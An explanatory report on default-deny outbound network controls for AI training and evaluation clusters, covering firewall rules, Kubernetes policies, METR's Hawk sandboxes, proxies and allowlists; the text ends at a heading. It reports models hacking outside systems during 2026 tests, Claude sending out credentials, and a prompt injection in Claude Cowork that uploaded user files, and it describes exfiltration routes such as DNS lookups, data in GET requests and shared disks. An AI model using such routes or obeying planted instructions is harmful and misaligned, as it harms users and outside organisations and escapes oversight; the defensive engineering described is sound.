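# Default-deny outbound networking for AI training and evaluation clusters, and why misconfigured connections stay open unnoticed

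## What outbound access is and why AI clusters restrict it

Outbound traffic, also called egress traffic, travels over connections that start inside a network and go to a destination outside it. A default-deny outbound policy blocks every such connection unless a rule explicitly allows it. The permitted destinations make up the allowlist. The practice is much older than modern AI, but it became urgent for AI developers in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

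### How a program reaches the outside

Suppose a script on a training machine needs a code library from pypi.org, the public store of Python software. Networks route traffic by numerical address, so the script first looks up the site's address on a name server. The machine then sends an opening message to that address, with a port number that identifies which service on the server it is for. By convention, encrypted web traffic uses port 443 and remote login uses port 22. If the server accepts, it replies, and the two machines exchange data until one closes the connection.

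"Outbound" therefore describes which side opened the connection, not which way the data moves. Downloads and uploads are both outbound connections. An organisation that lets its machines fetch pages from a website has usually let them send data there too, because a request can carry data. The name lookup also sends a message out of the machine, so a policy has to cover it.

A firewall is a program or device at a network boundary that passes or drops traffic according to rules, typically based on the address, the port and which side opened the connection. Most firewalls track open connections, so replies to a machine inside the network don't need their own rule. Home routers and many office networks block connections opened from outside and allow those opened from inside.

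AI companies usually run jobs in virtual machines or containers rather than directly on physical machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and one physical machine can hold many. A container is lighter. It bundles a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs, but shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the host. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across many machines, groups them into pods, and the containers in a pod share one network address. When a company rents its machines, they sit inside a cloud private network, which is a section of the provider's network where the customer chooses the addresses and the routes that lead out. Amazon calls its version a virtual private cloud.

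A sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine for executing code that a model writes or runs. The isolation mainly protects the host and its other programs. Internet access is a separate setting, so a sandbox can be very hard to break out of and still have unrestricted internet access. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI says it gave each agent (a model that works through a task by issuing commands) a usable computer and controlled the network boundary separately from the container.

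Containers on SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models, can reach the internet by default, according to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026). Customers can restrict that access through a virtual private cloud, but this requires extra configuration, which AWS warns they could get wrong. They can also turn on an isolation mode that prevents the containers from making any outbound calls.

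### What training and testing need from outside

A training cluster is a set of linked machines on which a company trains a model. The machines pass data through the model and adjust its weights, a very large set of numbers. They exchange a lot of traffic with one another, but for this work they need little from the internet once the data has arrived. Reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and shifts towards whatever scored well, complicates this because many of the tasks involve writing and running code. The cluster therefore also hosts large numbers of sandboxes running programs that nobody has reviewed.

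An evaluation environment is the set of networked machines on which developers test a model. A program called a harness gives the model a task, then runs the model's commands in a sandbox. For a hacking test, the environment also includes simulated targets. The model itself usually runs on separate servers, which the harness reaches through an API.

Training and evaluation both need software packages, since almost any program depends on libraries that other people publish. OpenAI's research containers fetched theirs from an internal mirror, a server holding copies of public packages. In the evaluation involved in the July incident, OpenAI meant to allow network access only for installing packages. Both kinds of work also need datasets, and a training run has to save its results. In Amazon SageMaker's isolation mode, a container cannot call even S3, Amazon's storage service, so SageMaker downloads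 the training data and uploads the finished model for it. AWS lists two of its ready-made containers, one of them for reinforcement learning, that cannot run in this mode because they need to access S3 directly.

Operators also use outbound connections to monitor jobs and check who is running them. When OpenAI cut back its connections after the Hugging Face incident, it kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some tasks also need web pages. OpenAI's environment could include a web cache, a service that fetched pages for a sandbox under central controls.

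How much of this list is necessary is debatable, and the estimate has been falling. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI now considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", and it has built a stock of saved web material for its agents to browse instead. For hacking tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends a single outside connection, to the model's own API, with the API keys kept outside the environment. A firewall rule can specify this connection quite precisely because Anthropic's services use a fixed range of addresses, which the company publishes for this purpose in *IP addresses*. Commercial sandboxes start from a slightly longer list. The sandbox described in Docker's *Policies* blocks outbound web traffic by default, and its "balanced"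 setting allows AI providers' APIs and package managers, among other destinations.

### The harms that outbound limits address

The oldest concern is theft of model weights. A developer can't lock the weights away during training because researchers need them on the research infrastructure. As OpenAI has acknowledged, this makes the infrastructure, and any credentials that open it, a target. An intruder who reaches the weights still has to transfer them out, and outbound limits restrict that transfer regardless of who the intruder is or how they got in.

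Outbound restrictions protect credentials as well as model weights. InfoQ (2026) describes a controlled exercise at Anthropic in which a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a plausible-looking instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside destination. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts, though this was one staged scenario and the ratio is not a general rate. Because the instruction came from a genuine employee, checking whether the user had authorised it would catch very little. A network that refuses unknown destinations stops the transfer regardless of who asked for it. Anthropic pairs this with a simpler precaution, quoted in Willison (2026), of keeping credentials out of the sandbox so that nobody can extract them from it.

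Compromised software is a related danger. Malicious code commonly connects to a server that its author controls, collects instructions and sends back what it has found. Packages are an obvious way for such code to reach a machine that installs them all day. AWS gives the example of a customer who accidentally installs a harmful public library, which then copies the customer's data to a remote host. One of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 worked the same way, except that a model wrote the code. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a security company automatically installed Python packages to scan them, and code from Claude then sent credentials out. Default-deny rules on the scanning machines would probably have blocked that transfer.

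The disclosures of 2026 mostly concerned a newer kind of harm, in which a model that can run code and reach the internet scans, logs in to or attacks computers whose owners have no part in the exercise. Anthropic now lists the risk of its own models "hacking out" of its systems alongside the theft of weights. Unlike theft, this harms outsiders and the developer may lose nothing, so a security team that watches for missing data or damaged machines has no particular reason to look for it.

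OpenAI said its earlier controls were meant to address uncontrolled outbound activity, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little "attribution or visibility" into what a model did on the network. If all outbound traffic has to go through one gateway, the gateway can also record which job contacted which address. Without such a record, it can be hard to establish afterwards whose model did what.

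Inbound rules don't cover these cases, because each connection starts inside the cluster. Stolen data leaves as an upload. Malicious software contacts its controller, and the firewall lets the instructions back in because they are a reply to a connection opened from inside. A model's attack on an outside website looks like ordinary browsing at the level of addresses and ports. Inbound rules still matter, since they keep many intruders out. But a cluster can refuse every connection from the internet and still let its own machines connect to anything outside. Anthropic says the models in its own July incidents did not have to break out of anything, because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in a third party's environment.

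Outbound limits do not stop data from going to a destination on the allowlist or prevent damage within the network.

### Models without their usual safeguards

A released model has several protections unrelated to the network. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, smaller programs that read its inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Developers often remove some of these protections for capability tests. A hacking test run with a classifier measures the classifier as much as the model, so a developer who wants to know the worst the model could do needs to test it without the classifier. OpenAI gives this reason for running such evaluations without production classifiers.

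Models have different safeguards at different stages of development. In the evaluations behind the July disclosures, Anthropic ran its models without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a general release, but the models kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes tests. Developers can't rely on safety training during a training run, because the model is unfinished. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed safety and alignment training, which makes a model behave as its developers intend.

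The tests themselves add to the risk. Anthropic observes that hacking evaluations favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. If a model tries something dangerous with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As an illustration, if *p* is one in ten thousand and *n* is ten thousand, the chance is about 63 per cent. A network rule that holds on every run is therefore more useful here than a model that behaves well on nearly all of them.

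AI clusters therefore rely on network restrictions for protection that other safeguards provide elsewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It also warns against relying on sandboxing alone. Anthropic similarly conceded that it had depended largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

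### What Anthropic and OpenAI have changed

Anthropic reported on 31 August 2026 that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The change was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April, before any of the incidents came to light. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos, then its newest model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the use of autonomous agents inside the company had outgrown the usual access controls. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The effort also cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, made internal services verify one another's identity, and tightened the isolated environments in which jobs run. Most teams had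 met their targets by early summer.

Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran on its behalf. A default-deny rule on Anthropic's clusters did not apply to a partner's network. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October the company also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

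OpenAI, by contrast, described research clusters that already denied outbound traffic by default, with a short allowlist, as early as June 2024. In the July 2026 incident, agents still reached the internet through the package service that the rules permitted. OpenAI says in its technical report that it is "narrowing or removing" outbound access across its research clusters, with firewall controls independent of the gateways and measures to stop a compromised job from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states the aim that one compromised job or supporting service should not be enough to open a way out. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models with no live internet access, behind network and cloud perimeters that cut off the entire cluster.

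## How a default-deny rule decides, and where it is enforced

A firewall with a default-deny policy makes its main decision when a machine tries to open a connection. It compares the first packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, with its list of rules. According to *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a basic packet filter can match on the source and destination addresses, the protocol, the direction of travel, and often the port numbers. The protocol is usually TCP, which sets up a connection before any data moves, or UDP, which sends messages without one. A packet filter does not examine the contents, so it can allow web traffic to an address but can't tell a download from an upload.

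### Rules in order

The five rules below could govern a group of sandboxes. They all apply to traffic from 10.0.5.0/24, the 256 addresses that begin with 10.0.5. A sandbox at 10.0.5.7 tries to open three connections, all over TCP to port 443. Connection A goes to a package mirror at 10.0.9.10, connection B to a credential store at 10.0.9.20, and connection C to an unknown website at 198.51.100.8.

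| Rule | Action | Destination | Protocol and port | A: mirror | B: credential store | C: website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | 10.0.0.2 (name server) | UDP 53 | no match | no match | no match |
| 2 | Deny | 10.0.9.20 (credential store) | any | no match | denied | no match |
| 3 | Allow | 10.0.9.0/24 (internal services) | TCP 443 | allowed | not reached | no match |
| 4 | Allow | 203.0.113.10 (model API) | TCP 443 | not reached | not reached | no match |
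| 5 | Deny | any | any | not reached | not reached | denied |

The firewall checks the rules from the top and stops at the first match. Connection B matches both rule 2 and rule 3, so the result depends on their order. If an administrator swapped those two rules, the sandbox could reach the credential store. Scarfone and Hoffman advise putting the most frequently matched rules near the top to speed up the firewall. This is safe only when the moved rules don't overlap with others that have the opposite action.

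If Rule 5, the final default, allowed traffic instead of denying it, connection C would succeed and nothing would change for A or B. Xie, Greenberg and colleagues, in *On Static Reachability Analysis of IP Networks*, use filters that allow traffic by default in their example of a company network. One filter allows database connections to a protected group of servers from a single approved office subnet and denies them from anywhere else. Another only blocks a protocol that attackers had used before. Each filter lets everything else through, so it blocks only the traffic its author thought to list.

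### Why replies get through

The firewall tracks open connections in a state table, so the download from the package mirror works even though none of the five rules covers the returning traffic. When the sandbox sends its opening packet, the firewall checks the rules and, if they allow the connection, adds an entry with both addresses, both ports and the connection's current state. Once the two machines complete TCP's opening exchange, the state changes to "established" and later packets that match the entry pass in either direction. The firewall drops an outside packet falsely marked as part of an open connection because it matches no entry.

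UDP has no opening exchange, so the firewall records only the addresses and ports. As Scarfone and Hoffman explain, the firewall lets in an answer from an outside name server only if it has already seen a matching query from inside. UDP has no closing exchange either, so the firewall deletes the record after a set time.

Amazon's cloud offers both stateful and stateless rules. Its security groups, which attach to a machine's network interface, contain only "allow" rules. Their order doesn't matter, and replies pass automatically. Its network access control lists, which attach to a whole subnet, use numbered "allow" and "deny" rules and stop at the first match. They keep no record of connections, so an administrator has to write separate rules for replies. The table above could go into an access control list almost unchanged, with reply rules added, but rule 2 has no equivalent in a security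 group. Microsoft's and Google's cloud firewalls keep state tables, as security groups do, but also allow "deny" rules and give every rule a priority number.

### How Kubernetes policies combine

Kubernetes network policy rules only add permissions. By default, a pod can open any outbound connection, according to the official documentation, *Network Policies*. Once at least one policy selects the pod and covers outbound traffic, the pod can open only the connections that an applicable policy allows. Each policy works within one namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster, and selects pods by label, a short tag that users attach to a pod.

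An administrator sets up default-deny by writing a policy that selects every pod in a namespace and allows no outbound traffic. Other policies then add exceptions. If one allows the package mirror and another allows the name server, a pod that both policies select can reach both destinations. If somebody adds a policy that allows the pod all outbound traffic, no other policy can block any of it. To keep the pod from reaching the credential store, the administrator would have to allow the mirror's exact address instead of the whole range in rule 3, and make sure that no other policy allows the range.

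This makes it easier to combine policies from several teams, because nobody has to work out whose rule comes first. However, any team that can write policies in the namespace can widen access, and no other team can veto the change. A namespace with no policies is completely open. As of version 1.35, the standard format cannot set a default for every namespace at once, although some third-party products can.

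Small omissions or formatting changes can alter what a policy covers. If a policy doesn't specify a direction, Kubernetes applies it to inbound traffic, and to outbound traffic only if it contains an outbound rule. An empty policy meant to block everything may therefore leave outbound traffic untouched. Two conditions in a single entry might allow only client pods in Alice's namespaces, but an extra hyphen splits them into separate entries, which allow every pod in Alice's namespaces as well as client pods in the local namespace.

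Kubernetes stores these policies, but it has no built-in ability to enforce them, according to *Get started with Kubernetes network policy*, Tigera's documentation for the network plugin Calico. A separate plugin has to filter traffic according to the policies, and on a cluster without one they have no effect.

Even with a suitable plugin, Kubernetes describes several gaps:

- If a pod starts before the plugin has processed a new policy, it may run unprotected for a while. The Kubernetes API does not reveal exactly when processing finishes. After that, the plugin must isolate new pods before they start.
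- A new policy may or may not cut connections that are already open, depending on the plugin.
- A pod can always exchange traffic with the machine it runs on, called its node.
- Some pods share their node's network address. Most plugins can't tell their traffic from the node's own, and so don't apply pod policies to them.
- A policy that denies everything is certain to stop TCP, UDP and one less common protocol, SCTP. The treatment of others, such as the ICMP messages behind the "ping" command, varies by plugin.

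The same default-deny policy also blocks name lookups, so most pods need an exception for the cluster's name server.

### Where the rules apply

An operator can enforce rules at several points between a sandbox and the internet. These points differ in what information about the traffic is available there and in who can change the rules.

| Enforcement point | Information available | Who can change the rules |
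|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | The program behind each connection, and possibly its data before encryption | Anyone with administrator rights in the sandbox, which may include the model |
| Host | Traffic from each container or virtual machine on that computer | The host's administrators, or code that has escaped from a sandbox |
| Cluster network | The pod, its labels and namespace, and the addresses and ports | Cluster administrators, and any account that can edit policies or labels |
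| Gateway | Traffic that leaves through it, but not traffic that stays inside the network | Network or cloud-account administrators |

A rule inside the sandbox can use the most detailed information but is the least protected from tampering. A model would find it much harder to tamper with the gateway, but the gateway doesn't stop one sandbox from attacking another. Scarfone and Hoffman note that attacks between internal machines often never pass through a network firewall.

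METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* documents a system that uses several of these points. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs tests on a platform called Hawk. Hawk normally places each test's sandbox on Kubernetes with outbound traffic denied by default. The sandbox can initially reach only the cluster's name server and the other pods in the same run of the task.

At the cluster level, Hawk uses the Cilium plugin, whose own policy format includes explicit "deny" rules. One policy covers every pod in the sandbox namespaces and blocks access to internal infrastructure, including the address where Amazon's machines get cloud credentials. Because the policy selects pods by namespace, nobody can evade it by changing a pod's labels.

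Hawk can also enforce rules on the host. For one type of virtual machine, software on the node controls the network from outside the machine, so code in the sandbox can't loosen the restrictions. Some sandboxes also contain settings that direct programs to a proxy, a server that makes permitted requests for them. The block doesn't depend on these settings, so a program that ignores them still can't connect.

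Allowed traffic leaves through a gateway that replaces the sandboxes' private addresses with a single public one, so an outside organisation can't tell which sandbox contacted it. Scarfone and Hoffman warn that a firewall doing this translation must log the private address, or many machines will look like one in its logs.

Task authors and the people who launch evaluations can open a Hawk sandbox to the internet, as can infrastructure administrators. At the "standard" isolation level, a task author can request internet access in the task's definition. A request for one container gives access to every container in that sandbox, except those explicitly cut off from the network. At the "strict" level, whoever launches the evaluation names the permitted destinations, and the task can't add to them. An operator can make "strict" the default, but the person launching an evaluation can still opt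 out.

The restrictions apply only to the sandbox. The harness has open outbound access because it needs to call the model and install packages. It also runs commands and transfers files in the sandbox through the Kubernetes API, which the sandbox's network policy does not restrict. METR treats the harness as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted, so the design depends on keeping code written by the model out of the harness.

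### Removing the network card

An operator can leave out a sandbox's network card instead of filtering its traffic. The sandbox then has no ordinary means of sending packets, so there is no rule to get wrong, no plugin to fail and no unprotected moment at start-up. Hawk can run strict sandboxes this way in virtual machines when a task needs no network.

In Docker, setting a container's network mode to "none" removes its network interface. Hawk's Kubernetes version translates the same setting into a deny-all policy that Cilium must enforce. Both should block the traffic, but the Kubernetes version depends on a working filter.

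Some of Hawk's sandboxes have no network card but can still reach approved websites. A relay carries each connection out of the virtual machine to a proxy, which decides whether to make the request. This brings filtering back, but it fails more safely than a packet filter on a sandbox with a working card. If the relay or proxy stops, the sandbox has no route out, whereas traffic may start to flow freely if the packet filter stops.

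The disadvantage is that the network no longer behaves normally. In some of these sandboxes, most UDP traffic fails, and the clock may drift because the machine can't contact a time server. The relay can also accept a connection before the proxy has reached the destination, so a port scan, which looks for services that respond, shows every port as open. This would spoil many hacking tests, so METR recommends a sandbox that keeps its network card for tasks that require scanning simulated targets.

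### Layers and routes

Enforcement points on the same route work in series. A connection succeeds only if all of them allow it, so the route as a whole allows the intersection of their permitted sets. Separate routes have the opposite effect. A connection needs only one that works, so the permitted sets of the routes add up. If A<sub>r,l</sub> is the set of connections that layer *l* on route *r* allows, the reachable set R is

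R = ⋃<sub>r</sub> ⋂<sub>l</sub> A<sub>r,l</sub>

An extra layer can shrink this set but never enlarge it, while an extra route can enlarge it but never shrink it.

Suppose a sandbox's main route has three strict layers. The host allows a package store, a model API and a logging service. The cluster network allows the package store, the model API and a dataset site. The gateway allows only the package store and the model API. Only those two appear on all three lists, so they are all the sandbox can reach by this route.

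Now suppose the machine has a second network card for storage traffic, and that network connects to the internet through an unfiltered gateway. The sandbox can then potentially reach everything, and adding a fourth strict layer to the main route would make no difference. The operator has to close the storage route or filter it. If the storage gateway allowed only the package store and a storage service, the sandbox could reach three destinations across both routes: the package store, the model API and the storage service.

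Xie and colleagues use the same logic to analyse whole networks. They assign each link the set of packets it can carry, and treat routing as another kind of filter, because a router drops packets for which it has no route. They then combine the sets by union and intersection. In their example, a company's filters stop general office computers from reaching protected servers. Their analysis shows that two planned backup links could break this isolation without any change to the existing filters. A backup link may carry traffic only after a main link fails, so a gap like this could go unused for a long time.

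The formula describes what a network could let through, not what its routers are doing at a given moment. It is also harder to apply when a device rewrites addresses. Kubernetes does not define whether rewriting happens before or after a policy takes effect, so a rule that blocks a range of outside addresses may miss a connection that was first addressed to an internal service. Even if every packet filter works correctly, traffic can also reach the internet through a permitted service that has its own access.

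Scarfone and Hoffman reach similar conclusions for traffic entering a network. They recommend the same policy at every entry point, and note that people often set up unofficial ones. They also recommend several layers of firewalls in case one fails, but warn that the administrator of an inner firewall may rely on an outer one that somebody later changes. Their solution is to repeat the relevant rules at each layer. They concede that this can be difficult when the products come from different manufacturers, and that layering makes faults harder to trace because an administrator has to check every firewall's logs.

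### What NIST recommends

Scarfone and Hoffman's 2009 guide for NIST generally recommends "deny by default" for both inbound and outbound traffic. A later passage in the guide is less strict about outgoing TCP and UDP traffic, because most organisations let their users reach a wide range of outside applications. That is a reasonable description of an office, but a poor reason to leave a training cluster open, since the cluster's needs are much easier to list.

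NIST's catalogue of security controls lists default-deny as a separate item, SC-7(5), which covers both inbound and outbound traffic. The older wording, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, applies the rule at "managed interfaces", meaning boundary points such as firewalls and gateways. The newer version, in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, lets an organisation apply it at managed interfaces, to systems it names, or both. An AI company could therefore apply default-deny directly to its sandboxes as well as at the edge of its network.

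Several related controls address weaknesses that a default-deny rule leaves. SC-7(3) limits the number of external connections, so there are fewer routes to filter. NIST notes that moving from IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, to IPv6 can add connections, because both run at once. SC-7(10) calls for regular tests of whether data can get out, and SC-7(12) for protection on individual machines. SC-7(18) requires the network to stay secure when a boundary device fails. SC-7(28), the strictest, prohibits direct connections between chosen systems and a public network.

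NIST has an overlay that adapts the general catalogue to high-performance computing. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May, and its stated scope includes training AI models. It starts from the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm, and adds advice on 60 controls. NIST writes such guidance for federal agencies, and private companies can choose whether to follow it.

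SC-7(5) belongs to that baseline. The 2025 draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) keeps it but adds no guidance, either for the cluster as a whole or for any of the four zones it divides a cluster into. The draft also includes the limit on external connections. It leaves out the controls on testing for leaks, protecting individual machines, failing securely and prohibiting direct public connections. A cluster could therefore follow the draft without ever testing whether its outbound block works.

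The draft recognises that users of these clusters write and run their own software, and it recommends isolating them to limit the damage from harmful programs. Its most specific advice on outside connections concerns speed. Users' connections to external systems should pass through an access zone, but inspecting every packet there can slow large transfers. Guo and colleagues suggest that operators may sometimes inspect a copy of the traffic and leave the original flow unimpeded. Inspecting a copy can reveal an unwanted transfer but can't stop packets that have already gone through, so the flow rules still have to block unwanted traffic.

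## Letting necessary traffic through: allowlists, proxies and package mirrors

A sandbox that installs Python packages needs an exception to the default-deny rule. An administrator can write one for a range of addresses or for a domain name. With a suitable proxy, the administrator can also restrict requests to a domain by type and by path, which is the part of a web address after the domain. All of these exceptions allow more traffic than the package download they were written for.

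| Exception | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Address range | Port 443 on 203.0.113.0/24 | Every site and service behind those 256 addresses, for uploads as well as downloads |
| Domain name | pypi.org | Everything the site offers, including uploads to other people's accounts |
| Domain and request type | Only download requests to pypi.org | Data placed in the web address or headers (labelled lines sent with each request) |
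| Domain, request type and path | Only download requests under /my-org/ on huggingface.co | Data placed in the headers or the rest of the address, for pages under that path |

A packet filter can restrict traffic to a range of addresses, but restricting request types and paths requires a proxy that reads each request. Since most web traffic is encrypted, the proxy has to decrypt it first.

### Matching names to addresses

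People write allowlists with site names, but packets carry numerical addresses, and the two don't match one to one. A large site may use many addresses and change them often, so a list of its addresses goes out of date. Content delivery networks also serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses, so a rule that opens one of those addresses opens all the sites behind it. METR similarly warns that if a host in an allowed address range relays traffic, as a shared load balancer does, the sandbox can also reach whatever is behind that host. At its strict level, METR's Hawk platform accepts ranges of at most 256 addresses, each on a single port.

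Sandbox products handle the mismatch differently, according to *Network Policy*, from the documentation of Harbor, a framework that can run tasks on several companies' sandboxes. Beam looks up each name in advance and converts it to address ranges, so it should have both problems. Vercel reads the site name that a program sends, normally unencrypted, when it opens an encrypted connection. This still works when addresses change, but on a shared network the program could give one site's name and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection. A filter that doesn't decrypt the connection can't detect this.

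Platforms also differ in how they handle wildcards. On TensorLake, an entry for *.example.com covers subdomains at any depth but not example.com itself. Beam doesn't support wildcards and Hawk's strict level rejects them, so whoever writes the list has to find every host that a job uses. Installing a Python package requires two hosts, pypi.org for the index and files.pythonhosted.org for the files. A download from Hugging Face can need two storage hosts that an entry for hf.co doesn't cover.

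### Name lookups as a way out

A sandbox that can't open any outside connection may still be able to send data out through DNS lookups if the rules let it contact its own name server. When that server doesn't know an address, it passes the query towards the server responsible for the domain. Anyone who registers a domain can run the server responsible for it, so a program can put data into a name under that domain and look it up. The query delivers the data to the domain's owner, and the answer can carry a little data back.

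A DNS name can have at most 253 characters, so one lookup can carry out perhaps 150 bytes of data. That is enough for an access key, but 2 terabytes of model weights would need about 13 billion lookups.

An operator can close the channel by making the name server answer only for internal names and permitted sites. Hawk goes further in some of its Kata sandboxes, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. The host machine answers the sandbox's lookups with placeholder addresses, and a proxy outside the sandbox makes the real connection. An ordinary Hawk sandbox can query the cluster's name server from the start, so its protection depends on which outside names that server will look up.

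### Metadata addresses, private links and shared storage

A rule about outside addresses doesn't cover destinations inside the cloud network, and some of those are as sensitive as the internet. One is Amazon's metadata address, 169.254.169.254, where machines get cloud credentials. Requests to it never pass through the internet gateway, so Hawk has to block it in the cluster network. Hawk also blocks 169.254.170.23, where pods can get their own credentials.

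A private link gives a cloud service an address inside the customer's network. Traffic to the service then stays off the public internet, and a rule that allows all internal addresses also allows the service. Hawk can use these links for Amazon's container registry, log service and secrets store. When an operator turns them on, the services get addresses in a subnet that sandboxes can't reach.

Rules for cloud storage should also restrict whose accounts a program can reach. Amazon's S3 holds data for many customers, so allowing the whole service could let a program upload files to a stranger's account if it has credentials for that account. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a control for this problem that stops anyone from writing model weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.

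Data can bypass network rules through a shared disk if one sandbox writes a file to it and another sandbox with internet access sends the file out. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, Hawk rejects storage definitions that a task author writes by hand, and a task can mount only volumes created as part of its own sandbox.

### From a task file to a network policy

At Hawk's standard level, the task author requests internet access in a short file that also lists the sandbox's containers. The file below describes a test with a practice website and a separate container for the answers.

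```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: agent-tools
    network_mode: bridge
  shop:
    image: practice-website
    network_mode: bridge
  scorer:
    image: hidden-answers
    network_mode: none
```

The model works in the "default" container. Docker calls its ordinary kind of network "bridge". Hawk translates the file into Cilium policies that let "default" and "shop" reach each other and the internet. The "scorer" container can't reach anything, including the name server, but it can still score the test because the network policy doesn't restrict the harness.

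Hawk can't give internet access to "default" alone, because its internet grants cover the whole sandbox. A narrower grant would add little protection here, since "default" could pass data between "shop" and the internet.

Access to the internet and access to other containers follow separate rules:

| Setting for a container | Internet access | Access to other containers |
|---|---|---|
| `network_mode: none` | No | None |
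| Only networks marked `internal: true` | No | Those on the same network |
| Nothing specified | Only if another container's setting opens it | All, if the file defines no networks |
| `network_mode: bridge` | Yes | All, if the file defines no networks |
| One ordinary network that every container joins | Yes | All |

A container set to "none" stays unreachable in every case. An author could miss the effect shown in the last row. Adding an ordinary network so that the containers can communicate also connects them all to the internet, unless the file marks the network as internal.

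Hawk rejects some files whose meaning is unclear or that it can't carry out:

- If one container asks for the internet and another is only on an internal network, Hawk would have to put the second container online against the author's instructions.
- If one container is set to "bridge" and another has no network setting, in a file that defines no networks, Docker would keep the two apart but Hawk would connect them.
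- If a container is set to "none" and also joins a network, the settings contradict each other.

At the strict level, the permitted hosts come from the evaluation set, the configuration for a batch of tests. If the set allows no hosts and a task requests some, Hawk won't start the task. But if the set lists some hosts and omits one that the task needs, METR says Hawk drops that host without an error. The test then runs, but its connections to that host fail, and somebody could mistake this for a failure by the model.

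Hawk does not automatically test the network before a run, so METR advises operators to read the generated policy before a sensitive evaluation and to look especially for entries that allow connections to the whole internet.

### What Hawk's proxy checks

Under the strict level, most Hawk sandboxes reach named hosts through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. If the evaluation set gives only a host's name, the proxy accepts only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs normally use to read from a site, and blocks any request with a body larger than one byte. Copying code from GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket involves sending some data, so for these sites the proxy also allows the requests needed to download code, but not those that upload it.

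An evaluation set can also contain rules for other request types and particular paths. The proxy checks these in order and applies the first match, like the firewall in the earlier example. Before comparing a path with a rule, it converts different spellings of the path to one standard form. It also removes headers that some servers allow to override the request type, path or host. Without these steps, the site could carry out a different request from the one the proxy approved.

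The proxy then looks up the host and refuses to connect if it resolves to a private, metadata or other reserved address. A domain's owner decides which address it points to, so without this check a permitted name could lead the proxy to an internal service that the sandbox isn't allowed to contact.

If a site requires a login, the proxy can add the credential so that the sandbox never receives it. E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, offers a similar feature that fills in stored secrets outside the sandbox. The operator must check for pages that repeat a request's headers in their reply, because they would expose the credential to the model. METR therefore requires each rule with a credential to list the paths where the proxy may send it.

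This checking makes some software fail. To read encrypted requests, the proxy presents its own certificate, the file that normally proves a site's identity, and then opens a second encrypted connection to the site. Programs in the sandbox have to trust that certificate, so a browser with its own certificate store can't open encrypted pages. The proxy also doesn't support WebSockets or gRPC, which programs use for longer exchanges. The network stays closed when these programs fail. Docker also makes a proxy on the host the only way out of its sandboxes.

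Hawk's proxy tries to log the type, host, path, result and matching rule of each request it forwards. It also logs refused requests, up to a limit. The log can lose entries, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the sandbox never made the request.

A single asterisk in an evaluation set's configuration can give a sandbox access to the whole internet. On several kinds of sandbox, this bypasses the proxy, so the operator loses the request log and the limits on request types.

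### Data sent to a permitted site

METR acknowledges that its controls can't stop every transfer to an allowed host. Kata sandboxes on restricted networks use a different proxy, which checks host names but limits request types only for GitHub, so a model could upload data to a permitted package index. The stricter proxy described above would block an ordinary upload, but a GET request can still carry data in its path, query or headers. Some sites also change state on their servers in response to a GET request, although web conventions discourage this.

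Data can leak even through a domain that has to be allowed, as happened with a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and has to reach Anthropic's API. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an outside researcher's report of a malicious file in the user's folder, with hidden instructions and the attacker's API key inside it. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it was going to the approved domain.

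Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", since it opens every function the domain offers. The company added a second proxy that passes a request to its API only if the request carries the session token issued to that virtual machine. This ties the exception to an account as well as a domain. Hawk's credential rules are less strict, because a sandbox can still put its own key in another header or the query.

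Anthropic put the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The proxy has the information it needs there, but code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with it. METR's proxies avoid this risk by running outside the sandbox. Anthropic also observed that the established isolation software in its products had been dependable, but the allowlist proxy it had built itself had failed.

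### Mirrors, saved pages and isolated training jobs

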